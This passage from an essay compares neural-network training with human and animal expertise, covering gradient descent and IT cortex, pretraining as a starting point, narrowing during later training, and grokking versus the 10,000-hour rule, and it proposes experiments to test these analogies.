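These comparisons don't require the brain to use backpropagation. Sörensen and colleagues treat gradient descent as a way to work out how a layered system should change to get better at a task. If IT cortex changes as the networks do, its position in the visual system and the demands of the task may explain much of the change, regardless of how its synapses produce it.

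This defence is strongest when the networks make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Good examples are the predictions about the mice's errors after restricted early training and about the information on object position in IT cortex. Sörensen suggests trying out an experiment on networks before running it with animals. This would be useful even if a network accurately predicted only behaviour and the general pattern of activity.

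The defence is weaker when researchers only look for a resemblance. Sörensen and colleagues acknowledge that the match between gradient descent and IT cortex may not be surprising if gradient descent gives the best way to improve at a task. They also had many networks to choose from. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps to show what learning contributes. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that a network's design alone made it somewhat similar to the human visual system, but its layers matched the order of the brain's processing stages only after it had learned to categorise objects.

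For the broad-to-narrow pattern, networks can therefore support claims about selectivity or division of labour in the brain when they predict changes in either. They can't yet support the claim that experts use less energy for the same reason that some networks become sparse.

### Where should the comparison start?

A person who takes up chess or surgery already has a brain that can see, move and remember, whereas a network with random weights can do nothing useful. Further training of a pretrained network is therefore closer to how adults acquire expertise than training from scratch is, and Sörensen and colleagues chose this comparison. They treat pretraining as roughly equivalent to evolution and childhood development combined.

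If we accept this, some of the most dramatic evidence for narrowing no longer applies to expertise, because the changes happen too early in training. The share of a ReLU network's neurons that are active falls from half to a few per cent while the network is learning its first useful features, and effective rank collapses at the start of pretraining. These changes may still be relevant to infant development, but even that comparison is loose, because a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, isn't random.

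The evidence from later training is less dramatic and more mixed. Larger Gemma 3 models tolerated having more of their activations set to zero after instruction tuning. Effective rank rose in two stages of Tülu's post-training and fell in the third. The circuits for newly learned facts became concentrated in fewer connections. The starting point also matters a lot. In Roger and colleagues' experiment with time series, effective rank fell far less in a transformer that had already learned language than in one with random weights.

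A trained network can also forget earlier skills. This is separate from loss of plasticity, so researchers studying whether expertise makes a learner inflexible need to test both whether it keeps old skills and how well it learns new ones.

A good experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model on a narrow skill and another on a broad mixture of text, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rates. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure all six kinds of narrowing on the practised skill and on unrelated ones. The copy trained on mixed text would act as a control, like the control group in a study of human practice. Without it, researchers could mistake the effects of more training in general for the effects of expertise.

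Comparing a human beginner with a pretrained network at least avoids treating the beginner's whole brain as random. But pretraining is an imperfect substitute for growing up. A language model may have been trained on far more text than any person has read and still have no experience of moving a body. Some human skills may also require much more change in the brain than others.

### Grokking and 10,000 hours of practice

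In *Training Neural Networks to Grok* (Communications of the ACM), Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University, compares grokking with the popular rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. He and his colleagues had found that image classifiers could grok when tested on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause mistakes. Baraniuk suggests that stable expertise, including the ability to handle new situations, may also emerge only after long training.

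He offers this as a possibility, and the article gives no data on human learners. The analogy also leaves out that a grokking network keeps repeating examples it already gets right. Someone who practises for 10,000 hours usually meets new problems and keeps making mistakes, so slow improvement over that time isn't evidence of grokking.

Even the monkey study doesn't show whether animals grok. The monkeys improved gradually on their training images, but the researchers tested them on new images only after training. They would have needed to test the monkeys on new images throughout training to find any delay between learning the examples and generalising.

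A direct test could use the kind of mathematical table on which researchers discovered grokking. People would learn half of a table of unfamiliar symbols and keep practising those entries after they could answer them all correctly. In every session, they would also answer questions about the other half, without being told whether they were right. If the analogy holds, they should improve suddenly on the unseen entries after a long delay. The delay should be shorter for people who practise more of the table, and nobody should improve on the unseen entries if the table's answers are random.

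The researchers would have to look at each person's results separately. Suppose ten people each jump from 10% to 90% correct, one person per week. Their average would rise by a steady 8 percentage points a week, which would hide every jump. The researchers could also make the opposite mistake and credit long practice for a jump that might have happened because someone suddenly noticed the rule and worked out the answers consciously. To tell the two apart, they could ask participants to explain their answers and check whether improvement comes sooner with extra practice than with the same amount of time without it.
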